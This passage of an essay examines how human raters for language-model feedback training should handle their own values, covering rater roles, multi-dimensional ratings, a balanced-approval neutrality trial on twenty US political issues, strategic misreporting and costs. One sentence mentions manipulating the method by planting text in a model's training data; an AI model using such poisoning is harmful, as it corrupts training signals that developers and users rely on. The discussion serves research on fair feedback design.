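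Someone still has to exercise authority over values, including by choosing the panel. González Barman and colleagues concede that deciding what makes the panel diverse enough is as hard as deciding which raters to recruit. The declaration also has opponents, so pluralists need a boundary that some people will consider biased, just as people who write neutral guidelines do.

But a boundary can leave raters much more to decide than a rule about emphasis does. A company might exclude the view that refugees' lives are worth less than other people's and still count the opinions of all raters who want to admit more or fewer refugees for other reasons. A rule to begin with the effects on the user's country decides between A and B for all of them.

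The difficult cases are views that only some people consider extreme. Many people would call it sexist to believe that mothers of young children should stay at home, while many religious families consider that reasonable. If company staff decide such cases by their own sense of what is extreme, they can bring back the values test that a pluralist wanted to avoid. A company that screened people by their beliefs would also have to question workers about religion and politics, and it might turn away useful raters, since someone prejudiced against one nationality may still be a good judge of an explanation of income tax. Setting limits on ratings would be less intrusive. For instance, the company could reject any rating whose written reason treats a group of people as inferior.

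The limits can also depend on what the ratings are for. A developer that wants to know how people will react to an answer has reason to record hostile and prejudiced reactions, because users will have them too. But training the model on those reactions gives prejudiced people influence over how it talks about the group they dislike. A company can therefore record a wider range of views than it trains on. If it does, it should publish its rule for excluding ratings and the number it removed, because otherwise it could advertise its raters as diverse after removing everyone who disagreed with it about refugees.

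## Fitting the instruction to the kind of judgment wanted

A developer that records hostile reactions to an answer but leaves them out of training wants to use the same raters both to learn how people will respond and to choose how the model should behave. One instruction about values can't serve both purposes, so the developer has to decide what a rating is for before telling raters what to do with their own views.

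### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three uses of ratings: applying the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, supplying evidence, and exercising authority on the public's behalf.

Raters who are asked to apply the designers' judgment, as OpenAI's were in 2022, set aside their own values and adopt the designers'. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with, because the ratings are only meant to reproduce their view. It doesn't matter whether the raters resemble the public. If the designers lean one way, raters who do the job well will produce ratings that lean the same way.

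Raters who supply evidence give the designers a reason to change their minds. Some evidence concerns facts, such as whether answer A describes asylum law correctly, and a rater's politics can only make those judgments less accurate. Other evidence concerns what a community believes, and a company can collect it in two ways that call for opposite instructions. It can hire people who are good at predicting what the community thinks and tell them to set their own views aside. Or it can recruit a sample that resembles the community and ask each person for their own view. If those people set their values aside, their answers would no longer show what the community believes. Americans are poor at predicting what offends their political opponents, which favours using the sample, at least on divisive subjects.

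If raters have authority, the company has a reason to act on their ratings even if the ratings aren't evidence of anything. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A parliament's vote for a tax is binding because of who its members represent, even if they aren't experts on tax. A single contractor hired online doesn't have that authority. Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to let them decide. These raters should use their own values, within limits. For example, someone judging whether an answer is harmful still has to apply a reasonable idea of harm.

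The company's agreement to be bound is the harder condition to meet. OpenAI's 2025 public survey didn't meet it because OpenAI remained free to reject the resulting proposals. The survey gave OpenAI evidence about public preferences but gave participants no authority over the rules.

| Purpose of the rating | Should raters set their values aside? | Whom to recruit | How to test them | How to combine ratings |
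|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Yes, and adopt the designers' | People who can reproduce the designers' choices | Match with staff's own ratings | Majority choice |
| Evidence about facts | Yes | People who know the subject | Known answers, agreement with one another | Majority choice |
| Evidence about a community's views | Only if they are predicting | A representative sample, or good predictors | Comparison with a separate survey | Percentages |
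| Authority | No | A random or representative group | Attention and comprehension only | A rule that people can accept as fair |

Coyne rules out agreement tests for the last two purposes, and the tests in those rows are possible substitutes. If the public is divided about refugees, low agreement among representative raters is an accurate result.

Majority choice suits factual questions because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will be right about 85% of the time. This doesn't hold when raters share a bias, since 25 people who all want to believe the same wrong employment figure will make the same mistake. So on factual questions, asking raters to set their politics aside protects the majority vote as well as the individual ratings.

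### When the parts of a process conflict

Besides fragmentation, which comes from vague instructions, Coyne describes two ways a company can go wrong by mixing these roles. Both can happen even when every rater understands the instructions.

In *self-defeat*, one part of the process undermines another. A company might ask raters what their community finds offensive, then dismiss those who disagree with its designers. Or it might recruit people with varied experience of harm, then average away the differences in their ratings. Coyne finds minor cases in well-known projects. For example, OpenAI wanted raters who would match its researchers, but it also asked candidates to assess their own ability to recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups. That ability would be more useful in raters supplying evidence of their own.

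*Misattribution* is a false public account of what raters did. If a company's staff wrote the worked examples and corrected the ratings, they keep most of the responsibility for the model's answers, even if the company seems to pass some of it on by saying "the public decided" or "we trusted independent experts." Coyne considers misattribution a particularly serious failure.

It also explains why a company can't train raters to match its designers and then present them as representatives of the public. Suppose a company draws 1,000 citizens at random, and 600 of them think an answer about refugees should open with the danger refugees face. The company gives everyone worked examples that open with the effects on the user's country, drops people who keep disagreeing, and finds that 95% of the rest choose answer B. The original group could represent the public because it was randomly selected,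 but the training and dismissals replaced the judgments it would have given. The company could honestly report that its raters applied a rule consistently, but not that citizens preferred B.

Some mixtures are coherent. A jury's verdict carries weight partly because jurors are good at finding the truth together and partly because they are chosen at random from the public, so evidence and authority can support each other. Similarly, if designers want whatever the community wants, raters who judge what the community's standards are both extend the designers' judgment and supply evidence.

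A company can also give the roles to different people at different stages. A representative panel could decide which considerations should come first in an answer about refugees, and trained raters or an AI grader could then apply the panel's rule. The raters would set their own values aside to follow the panel's rule instead of the designers'. The company would keep the discipline of detailed guidelines without claiming that the raters chose them, though its staff could still change the panel's meaning when they turned its decision into worked examples.

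### Splitting the refugee item into separate ratings

A single choice between A and B mixes questions that need different raters. Coyne's main recommendation is to split rating into dimensions and collect each one in the way that suits it. For the refugee item, the split could look like this:

| Dimension | Question | Who should rate | Do their own values count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the claims about law, numbers and costs right? | People who know asylum law or migration economics | No |
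| Compliance | Does the answer follow the company's published rules? | Raters trained on those rules | No |
| Fairness | Does the answer represent your side's view fairly? | People on each side of the refugee debate | Yes, but only on this question |
| Cultural acceptability | Is the wording respectful where you live? | People from the places where users live | Yes, as evidence of local standards |

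A neutrality instruction fits the first two rows but would do harm in the other two. An economist who wants fewer refugees should still confirm a correct figure in answer A. But if someone with the same view feels that A treats their concerns as an afterthought, the company needs to hear it, and an instruction to disregard personal views might stop them from saying so.

Splitting the rating also reveals some hidden value judgments. A and B could tie on accuracy, compliance and wording while each side rates them differently for fairness. The company would then know that the whole difference lay in emphasis.

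The best trial of splitting a judgment into separate ratings concerned safety rather than politics. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers either by overall preference or separately for helpfulness and safety. They agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which gives kappas of about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33 if chance agreement was 50%. Researchers who spot-checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate ratings but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

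Some of that improvement comes from having the designers, instead of the raters, weigh helpfulness against safety. Two raters who weigh them differently will disagree about which answer is better overall, but may agree completely when they don't have to do the weighing. This change helps if the designers' priorities are public, but hurts if the company needed to learn how raters' priorities differ.

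Separate ratings may also produce better models. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate ratings did significantly better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained on one overall preference. But the training method also differed, so the separate ratings may explain only part of the improvement.

### Who combines the ratings and sorts the questions

Once the ratings are separate, someone has to decide how to weight them, and an expert on asylum law can't say which weights are right. Suppose A scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for fairness, while B scores 84 and 78. With equal weights, B wins by 81 to 80. If accuracy counts double, A wins by about 83 to 82.

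Setting a minimum can work better than choosing weights. *Safe RLHF* tried seven fixed weights for harm. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did worse than a method that aimed for helpfulness under a limit on harm and adjusted the weight during training. A company could require a minimum accuracy score and let fairness decide among the answers that pass. With a minimum of 80, both answers would pass and B would win, but with a minimum of 88, only A would pass. The minimum is still a choice about values, but outsiders can understand and debate it more easily than a set of weights.

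Coyne acknowledges the problem and suggests applying the same three roles to it, asking whether designers, evidence or a representative body should settle conflicts between dimensions. This is consistent, but it only replaces the decision with another about how to make it, and eventually somebody has to choose without a further procedure to consult.

Assigning a question to a dimension raises the same difficulty. If economists judge the claim that immigration lowers wages as a matter of accuracy, their verdict could remove one side's argument from every answer. If people on each side judge it as a matter of fairness, an answer may have to include a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Whoever sorts the questions can therefore decide many of them before anyone rates an answer.

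One of Coyne's examples is open to dispute. He would have a body with democratic authority decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the result is a fact, but thinks refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Yet a majority that disliked the result could vote to keep the chatbot from stating it. It seems safer to split this question too. People who know the evidence would determine what is true. A representative body would decide only how much a chatbot should say about elections, and its rule would have to apply to every election, whoever won.

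Coyne argues that companies have a reputation at stake and perhaps an interest in their own speech, which favours letting designers decide matters of style. Leaving decisions with designers also makes it clear whom to blame. On political controversies, he gives more weight to legitimacy and favours binding input from the community. A company could follow this advice and still classify particular questions to suit itself, so it should publish how it classified the contested ones and why.

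### Asking each side whether an answer treats it fairly

For the fairness row, the company needs a way to turn several groups' verdicts into one choice. Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a method called maximum equal approval. People on each side of an issue say whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may also represent other views. The company then picks the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides.

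Suppose people who want to admit more refugees (side P) and people who want to admit fewer (side Q) each judge three candidate answers.

| Answer | Approval from P | Approval from Q | Pool that is 70% P | Balanced pool | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 80% | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Y | 60% | 62% | 60.6% | 61% | 60% |
| Z | 85% | 30% | 68.5% | 57.5% | 30% |

A pool that is 70% P picks Z, which most of Q considers unfair. A balanced pool picks Y, but only by one point over X. Y has the highest average approval across the pool only if P makes up between about 47% and 56% of the raters, so a small recruitment error would change the winner. Under equal approval, Y wins whatever the size of each group, as long as the company asks enough people on each side to measure their approval reliably.

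Under this method, raters keep their political values but answer a narrower question. Stray's wording is "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", which he contrasts with asking whether this is the text they want. A member of Q might want every answer about refugees to open with costs and still say that answer A treats costs fairly. Raters still need some restraint, because they mustn't rate an answer lower for including their opponents' views.

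Equal approval also conflicts with the idea of a representative body. If P is 70% of the country, a representative panel that voted on average approval would choose Z, while equal approval would still choose Y. Majority rule makes sense for a legislature deciding how many refugees to admit, and equal approval would be a poor rule there, because a country can have only one refugee policy at a time and somebody has to lose. A chatbot that explains the dispute doesn't have to make either side lose, so equal approval seems the better rule for how it describes the arguments.

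### A trial on twenty political issues

Stray and colleagues tested the idea in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant stated a position on four of 20 issues, which included mass deportation and birthright citizenship, and rated one AI answer on each of the four. The answers responded to 200 prompts, nearly all adapted from real Reddit posts. Five leading models each wrote an ordinary answer to every prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of about the same length.

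The researchers converted raters' agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). They discarded any kind of answer if another kind scored at least as high with both sides and higher with at least one. From the rest, they picked the kind with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. Among answers X, Y and Z, this procedure also selects Y.

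On a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing, conservatives gave the balanced answers an average of 0.68 and liberals gave them 0.69. Arguments for a person's own side scored about 0.75, and arguments for the other side scored below 0.5. Every issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 on both sides. That is encouraging, but 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval.

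The balanced format did best on 12 of the 20 issues, and ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini or Claude did best on the other eight. So a company that told raters to reward two paragraphs of equal length would sometimes miss the answer that both sides found most acceptable.

Grok's ordinary answers show why equal scores aren't enough. Averaged across issues, they scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals. That gap was as small as the one for the balanced answers, but both sides liked the ordinary answers less. Grok's answers also pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others, which the average hides. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals.

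On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26% lower than an answer that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side. If they are right, some raters were judging whether they wanted the text rather than whether it represented them fairly.

Raters in the trial also judged whether each answer was fair, and the results give mixed support to Stray's proposal. On average, they rated a balanced answer at most 2% lower on fairness than one that took their side, but just under 10% lower on general approval. Asking about fairness therefore seems to reduce the penalty for including the other side. But raters who fully separated fairness from agreement should have rated the balanced answer as clearly fairer, and the average rater didn't. Ratings on all the questions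 were also correlated, which suggests that asking a narrower question changes ratings less than its wording implies.

The trial also leaves the choice between A and B open. For half the prompts on each issue, the balanced answer put the supporters' paragraph first, and for the other half it put the opponents' first. This kept order from distorting the averages, but as a result they can't be used to measure how much people care about whose concerns come first.

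### Which groups count as sides

For each issue in the trial, the researchers divided people into two sides by their answers to a common survey question. This is more precise than dividing everyone into liberals and conservatives, since most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. But it allows only two sides per issue, so someone who wants to admit more refugees from war zones and fewer from elsewhere would have to pick one.

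A company could instead look for sides in data, for example by grouping people with similar opinions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently united group above a certain size. With five sides, that size is a fifth of the population. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, so a religious minority of 3% would have no guarantee of being one of them, however strongly the answer affected it. Refugees would have no guarantee either. They may have more at stake in the refugee item than anyone, but a survey that groups citizens by their views on admitting refugees would barely include them.

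Groups that qualify get the same weight whatever their size, which protects a minority of 20% far better than a majority vote would. It also makes the threshold very important, because a group just above it can hold down the score of any answer it dislikes, while a group just below it has no effect on the score. Stray points out that someone could exploit the threshold by making a position look more popular than it is, perhaps by planting text in a model's training data.

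The method has particular trouble with false beliefs. Stray would let a chatbot ignore the flat-earth theory in most answers, but include its best arguments when the user believes it or a policy debate depends on it. He hopes that better arguments will win. His approach may be respectful and even persuasive, but it gives raters no way to stop a popular falsehood from earning approval.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* offers a partial defence. If an answer exaggerates refugees' crime rate, people on side P should object, which would lower its score and push the company toward a more accurate answer. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and they tested only policy questions that depend on values. This also works only if one side notices the error. If both sides wrongly believe that refugees may claim asylum only in the first safe country they reach, nobody will object to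 an answer that repeats it. Checking accuracy separately, before asking either side about fairness, would catch some errors that approval can't.

An objection from the other direction is that equal treatment may preserve the existing situation when one side has much more power. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that equal weighting already helps small groups, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The first reply is weakest for refugees, because groups get equal weight only after someone has recognised them as a side.

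### Strategic ratings and the cost of asking everyone

People who know how a company will use their ratings may stop giving honest ones. In the example, side P likes Z best, but Z loses because only 30% of Q approves of it. If enough members of P falsely said that X and Y misrepresented them, P's approval of both would fall below 30%, and Z would win. About half of the P raters who honestly approve of Y would have to lie, along with about a quarter of those who approve of X. An organised group might manage that, though a single partisan couldn't.

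A side can gain the same advantage with sincere ratings if it is hard to please. If Q's members became less tolerant of opposing arguments and their approval of Y therefore dropped from 62% to 35%, Q's preferred answer, X, would win with at least 40% approval from each side.

No method of combining ratings removes this problem without a significant drawback. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for learning from people with conflicting preferences, including one designed to help whoever is worst off, give raters a reason to misreport. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result almost completely by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that rater, really cares about.

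Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method under which raters can never gain by lying must perform badly in some cases. Their proof uses a classic result about voting, that a rule no voter can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With 40 raters, such a method could deliver as little as a fortieth of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide. As a compromise, they propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and using the median, which an extreme rating can't move far. Under additional assumptions, this leaves raters little to gain from lying.

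These are worst cases in a mathematical model, not observations of paid raters, who may not know or care how one rating affects a chatbot. The risk also depends on what raters are asked to do. Raters asked to apply the designers' judgment will fail comparisons with staff ratings if they favour their own side too often. A company that asks raters for their own values can't use that check. It could still include answers written entirely from one side's perspective and look more closely at anyone on that side who repeatedly says these answers don't represent them.

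Asking every side about every answer would be expensive. In the US trial, participants received $2.25 or $3 for rating four answers, about 56 or 75 cents per answer. The researchers set the higher rate after running short of conservatives, so the cost can differ by side. The nearly 30,000 evaluations averaged fewer than 19 per answer, which was enough to compare kinds of answer across ten prompts per issue but not to decide reliably between two similar answers to one prompt.

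By a rough calculation, a full programme might cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million at the trial's rates. This assumes that a company has about 2,900 prompts asking for opinions or moral judgments, as many as Ouyang and colleagues had, and that 100 people on each of two sides rate four answers to each prompt, giving about 2.3 million ratings. Asking one question about each answer, instead of the trial's seven plus a required written comment, should reduce the cost considerably. A leading AI company could afford this for one country, but the cost would grow with each additional country or side.

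Stray therefore proposes training a model to predict how each side would respond, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices. This would make the method practical for millions of questions, but the predictions would need regular checks against what each side actually says, just as human raters' predictions would.
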